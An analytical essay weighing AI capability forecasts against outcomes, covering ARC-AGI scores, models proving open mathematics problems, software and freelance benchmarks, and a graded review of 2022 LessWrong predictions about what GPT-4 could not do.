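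When skills improve at different rates, the gap between them grows. A skill that doubles every four months improves eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every 20 months improves by about half. The ratio of the first to the second therefore grows about fivefold each year, even though both grow exponentially and a component analysis would find a large common factor.

The choice of benchmarks probably makes the common factor look more general than it is. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field because their tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. Naam (2026) makes a similar complaint about mechanically scored tests in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and contrasts their results with much shorter time horizons on work inside AI companies. If developers train models with automatic checkers and researchers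 also use them for testing, scores could rise together partly because all the tests are scored automatically. However, Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention, so the best-known tests may exaggerate models' weaknesses.

The benchmarks in METR's comparison leave out large areas of work. METR notes that they hardly measure the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

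## Unfamiliar problems and work that is hard to check

Benchmark scores don't settle how models will do on problems unlike anything in their training data, or on work that no program can score. In 2026 models solved unfamiliar problems that several sceptics had thought out of reach. They also improved at work that is hard to check, though they still fail at much of it, as sceptics expected.

### Pattern-matching or general reasoning

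François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued that the language models of 2024 could not reason about new problems and that making them larger would not change that. In Chollet's view, the models had been trained on so many solved problems that they could match most questions to a stored pattern, and people mistook this matching for reasoning. Chollet's argument implied that such models would never do the work of an AI researcher. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, called it "strikingly plausible" in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that models would be doing that job by 2027.

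A 2024 post on the Alignment Forum argued that forecasts of general AI depend on this disagreement. If language models can't reason generally, general AI needs at least one more breakthrough, and trend lines don't show when that will come. If they can, extending the trend lines is a sensible way to forecast. The post defined general reasoning as careful step-by-step thinking that also works in new situations, and treated it as a matter of degree. People's reasoning isn't fully general either, since hardly anyone can play seven-dimensional noughts and crosses in their head.

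The author's strongest evidence against the models came from planning puzzles about coloured blocks. Larger models did better at these, but scores fell to almost zero when researchers disguised the puzzles by changing the words. A model that understood the rules should still have solved them, although people would have struggled with the new wording too. In some versions objects could "feast" other objects, and in others random strings of letters replaced the words. Some failures may also have come from small errors adding up over many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi, and such failures become rarer as models make fewer errors.

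Four months later, the author added that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did much better on both the plain and the disguised puzzles, and that this should make people significantly more inclined to believe that language models can reason generally. The author had also given a 60% chance that a model from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude 4, with Python and repeated attempts, would reach 85% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, and a 75% chance for the generation of GPT-6 and Claude 5. Both forecasts came true, if GPT-5.6 counts as part of the GPT-5 generation. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 97.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 98.5% for GPT-6 in September. The second success adds little evidence of forecasting skill, since a later generation will almost certainly pass a mark that an earlier one has passed. The author also gave a 65% chance that the current architecture would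 eventually do original AI research, but admitted that nobody could really score that forecast.

### Whether models had discovered anything

Cole Wyeth, who studies the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, proposed a different test in 2025. He wrote that language models had memorised more than any person could, yet had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any science and had proved no theorem that anyone cares about. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, suspected that this claim was too strong and asked other readers for counterexamples.

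The replies were fairly weak. Demski had heard second-hand about a chemist whose failed synthesis worked after a language model suggested a change that the chemist couldn't find online. Someone else mentioned Google's AI co-scientist, which had proposed five hypotheses to a research team, including one that the team had confirmed but not yet published. Another reader found that the team had published a related finding and given it to the system. A better example was Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which used a language model to write millions of programs. A few of them built a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. This solved a problem of some interest to mathematicians, but the model was one part of a large automated search.

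One commenter argued that the question was badly posed. Mathematicians often find an insight by coming up with several half-formed ideas and discarding most of them. If a model supplies the ideas and a person filters them, both have contributed. If the person gets all the credit until the model can do everything alone, the model's progress will look sudden even though it took over the work gradually. This would partly explain why the successes of 2026 surprised so many people.

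When readers asked what would count, Wyeth said proving any open conjecture would, provided nobody had constructed the conjecture for that purpose. This resolution criterion is usable and was fairly demanding for early 2025.

In *A Bear Case*, published in March 2025, Thane Ruthenis made a broader forecast with about 80% confidence. Ruthenis described language models as able to solve a scattered set of problems, namely those with solutions in the training data and their close neighbours. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to make models reliable tools for certain tasks, but expected little of that improvement to carry over to work that is hard to check. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would bring small conveniences and "meaningless benchmark jumps", and reports of models innovating on their own would prove misleading or cherry-picked. Ruthenis also predicted that models would still be only tools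 in the 2030s and that general AI would need a different approach.

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis didn't expect longer chains of thought to lead to mathematics "being solved", but wrote that if they did, it might invalidate the rest of the predictions. A high score on the FrontierMath benchmark would not be enough, since Ruthenis mostly expected models to beat it by the end of 2025 anyway. The essay gives no threshold for when mathematics counts as solved.

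Wyeth changed position within a year, writing in late 2025 that the earlier view wasn't holding up well because it had underestimated how far reasoning models could go. Wyeth still saw no convincing original insights from the models but would have bet they were coming. In early 2026, after losing a bet about the length of tasks models can do, Wyeth thought general AI would more likely than not arrive very soon.

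### The ARC-AGI record

Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test whether a system can solve problems it hasn't seen before. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden tasks of the first version. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and the organisers kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved. One person might still not be able to solve them all.

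*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3%. By December, according to ARC Prize, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per task. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

Much smaller systems improved too. ARC Prize runs a competition whose entries must run offline on limited hardware, so they can't use a leading company's model. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning score on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that four teams passed 85%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry built on an open model that ran for twelve hours on four graphics cards. Several copies of the model write programs to transform the grids and test the programs on the examples. Another stage then inspects their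 solutions and revises the answers. The entry scored 87.22 on the competition's public leaderboard.

These scores refute the prediction that language models would keep failing such puzzles. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems, because only the rules were new. The type of puzzle had been well known for years, and developers could practise on similar ones. One of Frieder's entries, for example, used weights that had gone through extra reinforcement learning.

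ARC-AGI-3 was a better test when it came out in March 2026, because its games have no instructions and the format was new. Leading models scored under 1%. Later scores depended heavily on what the software let the model remember:

| Model | Date (2026) | Official harness | With retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
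| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 70.3% is ARC Prize's figure, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

GPT-6 Astra's play is hard to reconcile with simple pattern-matching. In a test where it could run code, ARC Prize watched it play a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols move. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Without code, it kept notes in a shorthand it invented, recording where objects were and which control moved each one.

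Gary Marcus had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he takes it as vindication that the system builds them. His point about what reasoning requires is fair, but a language model wrote the symbols, and in 2020 Marcus and Ernest Davis had argued that GPT-3 learned nothing more than correlations between words. If GPT-6 Astra learned to build such models from further training, the weakness they saw was not a permanent limit of language models.

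OpenAI may have trained its models on similar games between March and September. If so, the games were no longer unfamiliar within six months of their release. Forecasters should expect the same of any test that gets attention. Models could still fail at kinds of problems they haven't seen, even after they learn to solve every published example.

### What the setup means for a forecast

ARC Prize's two harnesses test different abilities. With the provider adapter, which keeps the model's private reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the games, so it evidently could work them out. In the standard harness, as ARC Prize defines it, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. GPT-6 Astra therefore also had to pick out and write down what it would need later, which it did less well.

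The amount of reasoning also affected scores much more in the standard harness than with the provider adapter, and more reasoning was not always better. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting. In the standard harness, it scored 17.5% at low effort but 35.2% with reasoning switched off. Perhaps a little private reasoning is worse than none if the software then discards it, because the model puts less into its notes. A forecast about the standard harness therefore has to specify the effort level.

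Even the ranking of models can change with the test setup. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard harness, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's results page lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2, presumably with its memory features on, and 100% for GPT-6.2. A bet on which company would lead in November could therefore be settled either way, depending on which results were used.

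The rise from 7.8% in July to 99.9% in September reflects both a better model and a more generous harness. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning when it scored 38.3%, so most of the rise from there to 99.9% must have come from the model, unless the public games are much harder than the semi-private ones. The title of The Next Web's article, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore gives the harness too much credit. Scores in the official harness also rose steeply, so a forecaster in July would have needed to predict a very large improvement in two months whichever setup they chose.

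### Open problems in mathematics

An open problem has no published solution for a model to recall, though the model's training data may contain useful ideas. By early 2026, models were solving some open problems. Simon Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had worked on a problem for several weeks before learning that Claude Opus 4.6, released three weeks earlier, had solved it. Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

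In August OpenAI published ten results on problems whose main question, it said, had seen no progress for at least a decade. One concerns games with two cooperating players who can't talk to each other. A referee asks each player a question, and they win if their answers fit together. Suppose they can win at most 90% of the time. If they play n copies of the game at once, their chance of winning all of them can be higher than 0.9ⁿ, because each player sees all n questions before answering and they can arrange to make their mistakes in the same batches. Ran Raz proved that the chance still falls exponentially as n grows. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved only a slower, polynomial fall for players who share entangled quantum particles.

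The difference between the two kinds of fall is large at 10,000 copies, where a polynomial bound such as 1/√n gives 1% and even a slow exponential bound such as 0.999ⁿ gives 0.0045%. Yuen worked on such theorems for a couple of years in graduate school, and writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the exponential version had been a favorite problem since 2016. OpenAI's model proved it. Mathematicians clearly cared about this theorem, and nobody had made it up to test an AI. The ten results therefore met the standard Wyeth had set the year before.

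In September OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how much it resists flowing) and f an external force. The question is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Viscosity slows the fluid down, but the term (u·∇)u can concentrate motion into ever smaller and faster whirls. If a whirl shrinks to half its width and doubles its speed, its volume falls to an eighth and the square of its speed rises fourfold, so its energy halves. A limited supply of energy therefore can't prevent an endless series of such whirls.

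Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that OpenAI had 10,000 AI agents working on the Navier-Stokes problem, and that they found a flow that reaches infinite speed when a suitable smooth force acts on it. According to *Scientific American*, this solves the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, though many experts had pictured the problem without an outside force. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had relied heavily on AI, released a proof without the force. Terence Tao discusses their proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

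The basic strategy came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing such flows with outside forces. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Training data can also contaminate a result even when the problem has no published solution. In a statement that Willison reproduces, OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the unpublished work of Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had used its products. OpenAI can't rule out that anonymised data from such use helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

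Nobody can work out a success rate from the August results because, as Willison noticed, OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had tried without success. The October release did allow an estimate. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, the company posted solutions or progress on 372 problems, then withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* puts the number attempted at about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each.

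That is a success rate of about 9%, counting partial progress. A forecaster estimating whether this model would solve a particular problem on the list should have started well below 50%, even though a forecast that it would solve hundreds of them was correct. The rate also depends on how the model is run. OpenAI used far more computation on Navier–Stokes than on a typical problem on the list, and the model would probably have solved more of the listed problems with more attempts.

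### Which sceptical claims survive

Wyeth's claim that language models had contributed nothing important is now false. So is Ruthenis's prediction that reports of AI innovation would turn out to be misleading, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check many of the proofs. The prediction about GPT-6 also looks wrong, given the model's results in ARC-AGI-3 and mathematics. Ruthenis meant models trained with vastly more computation, and OpenAI's GPT-6 may not be one of them, but that makes the gains more surprising. Cotra reviewed forecasts in mid-2026 in *Hurtling through 2026* and also found that progress in mathematics was ahead of expectations.

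Chollet's claim is harder to judge. It concerned "the current approach", which in 2024 mostly meant training models to continue text. Reasoning models add a long stage of reinforcement learning, so a defender of the claim could call them a different approach. But they are still language models that produce one token at a time, and the claim was that making such models general would take something fundamentally new. If reinforcement learning counts as fundamentally new, the breakthrough came within months. In either case, forecasters who expected a long delay because of the claim were wrong.

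Some sceptics now make narrower claims. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), admitted in February to misjudging even existing models, but asked whether a model could invent a concept as fruitful as a scheme, the basic object of modern algebraic geometry. Proving a conjecture is different from inventing the ideas used to state it. Models have come up with new methods, though. An output from GPT-5.4 Pro suggested one for sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, and mathematicians used it to prove two conjectures from 1966. They think researchers had overlooked the method since 1935. A useful method is still much less than a new branch of mathematics, and Litt gave no threshold or date, so it will be hard to say when a model has invented the kind of concept he asked about.

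Discovery has sped up more in some fields than in others. METR's August note *Q* (2026) found a sharp rise in newly discovered security flaws, a smaller rise in mathematical results, and no dramatic change in optimisation, the search for faster or cheaper solutions to known problems. METR counted only public discoveries and published the note before the larger mathematics releases of the autumn.

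Marcus expects GPT-6 Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where answers are easy to verify. ARC Prize has a similar reservation about its own games, which have fixed rules and definite goals. Research mathematics is open-ended in some ways, but a finished proof is either right or wrong. Neither the games nor research mathematics can show how well models do when nobody can quickly tell good work from bad.

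### Software that a model can test itself

Ryan Greenblatt found in early 2026 that ease of checking mattered more than expected. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), Greenblatt divides tasks into three groups:

| Kind of task | Can developers score it in training? | Can the model check its own work? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
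| Easy to verify | yes | yes | copying a program's behaviour exactly |
| Scored only by developers | yes | no | a test with a hidden answer key |
| Hard to check | with difficulty | no | choosing a good experiment |

Developers can train models on the first two groups with automatic rewards. But the performance gap between those two groups seems much larger than the gap between the second and the third. Greenblatt's explanation is that a model can use a check while it works. It can write tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat this until its budget runs out.

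A calculation with invented numbers shows how much checking can help. Suppose a project takes 200 steps and the model makes a serious mistake in 2% of them. Without checking, it finishes without a mistake 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 2% of the time. If tests catch 95% of the mistakes and the model repairs those, only 0.1% of steps leave a mistake behind, and the success rate rises to 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82%. The model can then complete projects about 20 times longer with a 50% success rate, although it still makes mistakes in 2% of steps.

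Greenblatt had expected time horizons to be about four times longer on easily verified software tasks that needed few new ideas than on METR's tasks. The observed gap was around twentyfold, and Greenblatt thought it could be well over a hundredfold. As of March 2026, this put the horizon for 50% success on these tasks somewhere between a month and several years. The horizon for 90% success was much shorter.

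These estimates rest partly on Greenblatt's own trials. In two software projects that might take people 3 to 30 years, the models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of work after an hour or two of written guidance. In one project, their program matched or nearly matched a large commercial one in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The code was poor, and the models often chose the wrong thing to work on and tended to stop before trying serious improvements, though repeated testing made up for much of this.

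The models did less well at improving an AI system that experts had already optimised. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, mostly through small adjustments. They had trouble finding good ideas and judging which to pursue. Greenblatt saw the same weak judgment in attempts to automate safety research, and believed it was improving more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks.

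This helps explain the results in mathematics. Mathematics belongs in the first group because a model that can use Lean can check its own proofs. But hard proofs also need new ideas, and Greenblatt treated that need as a separate source of difficulty. The 2026 results in mathematics suggest that models can overcome this difficulty when they can check their work.

Greenblatt also forecast that horizons on software tasks of this kind would reach years to decades at 50% success by the end of 2026. The 27-hour horizon METR measured in November doesn't contradict this, because METR used a different set of tasks. But it may be impossible to score the forecast, because there is no agreed set of tasks that take people years.

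### Freelance projects and laboratory research

The Remote Labor Index measures work whose quality people have to judge. AI agents receive real projects that clients once paid freelancers to do, and the score is the share of projects on which judges consider the agent's result at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika and colleagues, reported that the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

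GPT-6 Astra fell short of the professional on about four projects in five, although it had solved nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games. These results fit the claim that models do best on checkable tasks, but they count against the stronger claim that progress won't carry over to other work. A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with Ruthenis's picture of a few reliable tools that fail outside their own tasks, unless developers trained directly on work very like these projects.

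Progress was still slower than on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where scores rose from 3% to 37.6% in about seven months. Scores on the Remote Labor Index took thirteen months to rise by a similar amount. The comparison is rough, since the same gain in ability can raise one benchmark's score more than another's. Human-level work on the Remote Labor Index may also correspond to a score well below 100%, because a second freelancer probably wouldn't match the first on every project.

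OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the agents used in the company's own research completed, without help, 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Someone who ranked these two by how easy they are to check would probably have got the order wrong, because code usually comes with tests and monitoring seems to call for judgment. One possible explanation is that Greenblatt's definition requires checking to be both possible and cheap, and testing code for a system that serves millions of users may take expensive runs at full scale. Monitoring may also be mostly routine. These explanations are easy to find in hindsight, but a forecaster would have needed details of the work that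 outsiders rarely have.

The success rate also depends on which tasks staff delegate. It understates progress if they delegate harder work as the agents improve, and overstates it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents fail. Even so, a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a time horizon of somewhat under three hours, roughly a tenth of the 27 hours METR measured on tasks with checkable answers. In March, Greenblatt had estimated that the gap between METR's older tasks and ordinary work inside AI companies was a factor of two or three. The two comparisons use different tasks and models, so they don't show that the gap has grown, but METR's latest figure would have been far too optimistic as a forecast of everyday research work.

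## Forecasts of what GPT-4 would be unable to do

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Users of the forum LessWrong had twice tried to list what it would be unable to do. They wrote before they could try the model, so their lists can be checked item by item. The older thread, *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?*, dates from when GPT-3 was still OpenAI's leading model. A user called Algon asked the question again in *What’s the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won’t be Able to Do* (2022), which LessWrong's *GPT* index dates to 20 August 2022, almost seven months before the release.

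One participant in the older thread defined GPT-4 as a successor to GPT-3 that would appear before the end of 2022 and have at least ten times as many weights. GPT-4 was released ten weeks after that deadline. OpenAI did not publish its size, but Stephen McAleese, who had made a numerical forecast of the model, estimated in *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* that it had 300 billion to 1 trillion weights, about two to six times as many as GPT-3. Taken literally, the definition voids the forecasts that rest on it. Grading them against the released model is more useful, but predicting that a model ten times the size of GPT-3 would fail at a task was a bolder claim than predicting the same of the actual GPT-4.

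### Multiplication and 400 trillion weights

A commenter in the older thread would have been surprised if GPT-4 could multiply five- or six-digit numbers with more than 90% accuracy. Another worked out how large a model would have to be to do it. Going from 13 billion to 175 billion weights had raised GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit multiplication from about 10% to about 30%. In subtraction, accuracy had fallen by about 90% between two-digit and five-digit problems. The commenter therefore assumed that a model with perfect two-digit multiplication would get about 10% of five-digit products right, and that every further jump of the same size would triple its accuracy:

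| Weights | Two-digit products | Five-digit products |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 10% | |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 30% | |
| 2.4 trillion | 90–100% | 10% |
| 32 trillion | | 30% |
| 430 trillion | | 90% |

That rounds to 400 trillion weights. The same thread contains an offer to bet a dollar at even odds that GPT-7 would do the multiplication in a tax return with 90% accuracy.

Tripling could have worked as a rough guide to low scores, but it can't be a general law, since the next step after 90% would be 270%. The bigger mistake was to treat GPT-3's immediate answers as a measure of what any model of that size could do. One person in the thread replied that a new architecture or tokeniser might change the result drastically. The person who had doubted that GPT-4 could multiply became less sure, because developers can easily generate correct multiplications to train on.

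In Algon's thread, someone predicted that GPT-4 would get the middle digits of five-digit products wrong, even with a chain of thought. A tester asked it to work out 12,345 × 13,579 step by step. GPT-4 answered 167,461,605, but the correct product is 167,632,755. The first three digits and the last one were right, but the five in between were wrong, as forecast. In its working, GPT-4 also labelled 111,105 as 5 × 12,345, when it is 9 × 12,345.

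Another user got the correct answer with three prompts. The user first told GPT-4 only to multiply each digit of one number by the whole of the other and list the products, then to check those products and add the right number of zeros to each, and finally to add the results one at a time, in separate sentences. If McAleese's size estimate is right, GPT-4 got this product right with at most a four-hundredth of the weights in the extrapolation. This shows that written steps and a careful prompt could partly make up for a smaller size than the commenter had thought necessary, though one correct product doesn't establish 90% accuracy.

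### Claims too vague to grade

Another exchange in the older thread was about claims worth a $100 bet at 2:1. One reply was that GPT-4 "would propose a legal next move to all 1000 random chess games". Because the thread was about things GPT-4 would fail at, the reply could mean either that GPT-4 would manage this or that it would not.

A calculation further down the thread suggests that success was unlikely. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, had made illegal moves about 10% of the time after extra training on 2.8 million games. The calculation assumed that GPT-4 would be as many times larger than GPT-3 as GPT-3 was than GPT-2, and that errors would fall in line with a published scaling law:

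(175 ÷ 1.5)^(2 × 0.076) ≈ 2.1

This halves the rate of illegal moves to about 5%. At that rate, the chance of 1,000 legal moves in a row would be 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 in 10²³. Even odds would require an error rate of 0.07%. LessWrong's *AI Capabilities* index lists a March 2023 post by Erik Jenner titled "Sydney can play chess and kind of keep track of the board state" (Sydney is a name for Microsoft's Bing chatbot). Kind of keeping track of the board is far short of making 1,000 legal moves in a row, but whether the commenter was right depends on which way they meant to bet.

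A forecast about school science had better terms. GPT-4 would receive the text of elementary or high school science textbooks without the end-of-chapter questions, then have to answer them. It could discard up to three obviously nonsensical replies per question. The forecaster expected it to get at most half of the questions right. For questions that require combining ideas, the forecaster predicted 1% and was willing to bet on less than 10%. The examples came from a fifth-grade book and included whether you would weigh the same on the sun as on Earth.

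The forecast is almost certainly wrong, though nobody in the thread ran this test on GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of school and professional subjects. Choosing from four options is easier than writing an explanation, but a model that scores this high seems very unlikely to fail nine in ten questions for ten-year-olds. The forecaster gave no probability to score.

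Another forecaster had been trying to get GPT-3 to write better software tests than Hypothesis Ghostwriter, a program that generates tests for Python code. They expected GPT-4 to do much better than GPT-3 but still fall short of Ghostwriter unless it had extra training on the task. Grading this forecast would require a measure of test quality, which the thread doesn't give. The forecaster thought GPT-3 was getting the right idea, while a critic called the same output "word salad, not code".

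The most confident of the major claims in Algon's thread was that GPT-4 would be unable to contribute to the core tasks of AI programming. Its author gave 95% to each of several statements, for example that if GPT-4 produced ten ideas for improving itself, an AI researcher would consider all ten very unlikely to work. Critics objected to words like "every" and "always". One pointed out that the research literature is full of plausible ideas that nobody has tried because they cost too much, and that GPT-4 could repeat those. The author then relaxed the claim to say that fewer than one in 200 of GPT-4's ideas would be valuable. This threshold is clear, but testing it requires an expert willing to read 200 ideas, and nobody in the thread did so.

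### Trying the tasks on GPT-4

Other claims were easy to check in a chat window, and people returned to the thread in 2023 to check them. One forecaster had been 90% sure that GPT-4 would be unable to give the current date, but lowered this to 80% after a reply that Google's LaMDA could already look things up online. The forecaster conceded after OpenAI included the date in the text GPT-4 receives at the start of a conversation. Another participant had said in advance that such a fix would be "totally uninteresting". That was a fair opinion, but it was not part of the forecast.

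The forecaster was 65% confident that GPT-4 would be unable to reverse short strings. Shortly before the release, the forecaster narrowed the prediction to strings of about 80 to 100 characters and excluded tools and special training. GPT-4 correctly reversed a 76-character sentence. Bing, which ran on a version of GPT-4, made two small mistakes on the same sentence but got all three of the forecaster's original prompts right. The forecaster called the prediction a miss, which was generous to GPT-4 because nobody had shown that it could consistently reverse strings of 100 characters.

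Another forecaster was about 85% sure that GPT-4 would be unable to tell what a picture made of typed characters (ASCII art) shows. When they tested it themselves, GPT-4 succeeded very roughly 20% of the time. It did fairly well on the simplest figures and almost never recognised complex ones. They first posted the result as "40/50", apparently a slip, and later corrected it.

The forecast about counting gave a probability of more than 60% that GPT-4 would be unable to count reliably how often a word occurs in a sentence, "except possibly for single digit numbers". Testers gave GPT-4 a rhyme about lice and mice in which "all" occurs five times, and one of them reported that it solved the problem. Because the forecast made an exception for numbers that small, the test doesn't show whether the forecast was right.

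Nobody tested the forecast, made with 90% confidence, that GPT-4 would play a newly invented game as complex as chess worse than an average human beginner. It did badly at much simpler games. In one of them, four pebbles sit on a two-by-two grid, players take one pebble or two neighbouring ones, and whoever takes the last pebble wins. The second player can always win. If the first player takes one pebble, the second takes the one diagonally opposite, which leaves two that nobody can take together. If the first player takes two, the second takes the other two. GPT-4 answered that the first player wins. It solved the game only after a user had asked leading questions and told it to write out every possible sequence of moves. Someone later posted a new answer and commented that GPT-4 now solved the game fine, but another reader pointed out that it had again wrongly named the first player as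 the winner.

Another forecaster was 70% sure that GPT-4 would be unable to say anything insightful about a chess variant in which pawns can move up to six squares on their first move. One example of a good answer was that a pawn with an empty file ahead could become a queen at once. Bing answered that pawns would promote much more easily, so a pawn with no enemy pawns in its way would be a big advantage. This answer seems good enough to count as a success, though the forecaster did not judge it.

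Another forecast can be judged right or wrong depending on whether one goes by its wording or its intention. A forecaster described a café review that included the sentence "Entirely full of bees" among ordinary praise, and guessed that the next review GPT-4 wrote would ignore the bees. It did, but the three after that all mentioned them, and one treated them as a sign of the café's commitment to sustainability. By then, two readers had argued that human reviewers might ignore the bees too, because the first reviewer was probably joking.

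The table below collects the main claims. The test results come from replies in *What’s the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won’t be Able to Do*, where most testers were volunteers who tried a prompt once or a few times.

| Claim about GPT-4 | Stated confidence | Result in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't multiply five- or six-digit numbers with over 90% accuracy | "surprised" otherwise | One product wrong, then right with better prompts; accuracy unknown | Exact with a code tool |
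| Legal moves in 1,000 random chess games | 2:1 bet, direction unclear | Too vague to grade | Too vague to grade |
| Under 10% on textbook synthesis questions | Willing to bet, no odds | No direct test; almost certainly wrong | Far behind current models, which prove open conjectures |
| Writes worse software tests than an existing program | None | Too vague to grade | Models write tests, run them and fix what fails |
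| Plays a new chess-like game worse than a beginner | 90% | No direct test; weak at simpler games | GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on most ARC-AGI-3 levels |
| Can't reverse short strings | 65% | Wrong | One line of code |
| Can't read ASCII art | 85% | Mostly right | No matching test |
| Can't reliably count a word ten or more times | Over 60% | No relevant test | One line of code |
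| Can't play Twenty Questions honestly without written state | None | No test, but theory supports it | Still a problem when software deletes private reasoning |
| Can't compute parity for every string without written steps | None | No test | No matching test |
| No use in core AI programming | 95% per statement | Too vague as first worded; no expert test | OpenAI's agents complete 46% of assigned research tasks of two to four hours |
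| Can't give today's date | 90%, then 80% | Wrong | Wrong |
| Can't explain strategy in a chess variant | 70% | Probably wrong | No matching test |
| Can't reliably write limericks that rhyme and scan | 80% | Right, according to the forecaster | No matching test |

The forecast about Twenty Questions has held up best. Its author predicted that GPT-4, without external memory, would respond to a request for its secret by inventing one that fit the game so far but differed from the one it would have given at the start. Researchers proved the underlying limit as a theorem in 2026, and ChatGPT Voice still contradicted itself in similar games that November. The author also explained why GPT-4 would fail and under what condition it might not, which few other forecasters did. However, the forecast cannot be given a Brier score because it did not include a probability.

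### Scoring the forecasts

Only five of these forecasts have both a probability and an outcome that one can reasonably assign:

| Forecast of failure | Stated chance | What GPT-4 did | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's date | 80% | Succeeded | 0.64 |
| Chess variant | 70% | Succeeded | 0.49 |
| Reversing strings | 65% | Succeeded | 0.42 |
| Limericks | 80% | Failed | 0.04 |
| ASCII art | 85% | Mostly failed | 0.02 |
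| Average | | | 0.32 |

The forecasters did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. But the result depends heavily on how the forecasts were marked. The limerick forecaster thought that Bing's limerick scanned well enough and that GPT-4's were pretty good, but did not consider them reliable, and so counted the forecast as correct. If a stricter judge counted both the limericks and the ASCII art against the forecasters, the average score would rise to 0.58. If Bing's remarks on the chess variant were judged too shallow to count as a success, the average would fall to 0.24.

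The choice of which forecasts to test may matter even more. People tested what they could check in a few minutes and did not test most of the very confident claims. Besides the 90% on the new board game and the 95% on AI programming, the limerick forecaster had offered odds of 12 to 1 that GPT-4 would lose to them at chess and 30 to 1 that it would fail to solve a maze drawn in typed characters. If all four of these forecasts were right, which is plausible for the GPT-4 of 2023, the average over nine forecasts would be 0.18, which would make the forecasters look fairly good.

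Five forecasts are also too few to reveal much about calibration. If all five forecasters had been perfectly calibrated and the outcomes independent, three or more would still have been wrong about 9% of the time. But the outcomes weren't independent, because they all concerned the same model. If the correlation between outcomes were only 0.2, five forecasts would provide about as much information as three independent ones.

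Forecasts can avoid some of these problems by fixing the question and the version of the model, so that forecasters can't argue afterwards about which model they meant. Carlini (2023) did this in an online game, released in August 2023, that shows players a question and asks for the probability that GPT-4 answers it correctly. GPT-4 was already out, so the game tests whether people know what an existing model can do. Carlini suspected that most people who speak confidently about the limits of language models don't know what the models can do.

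### Where the errors came from

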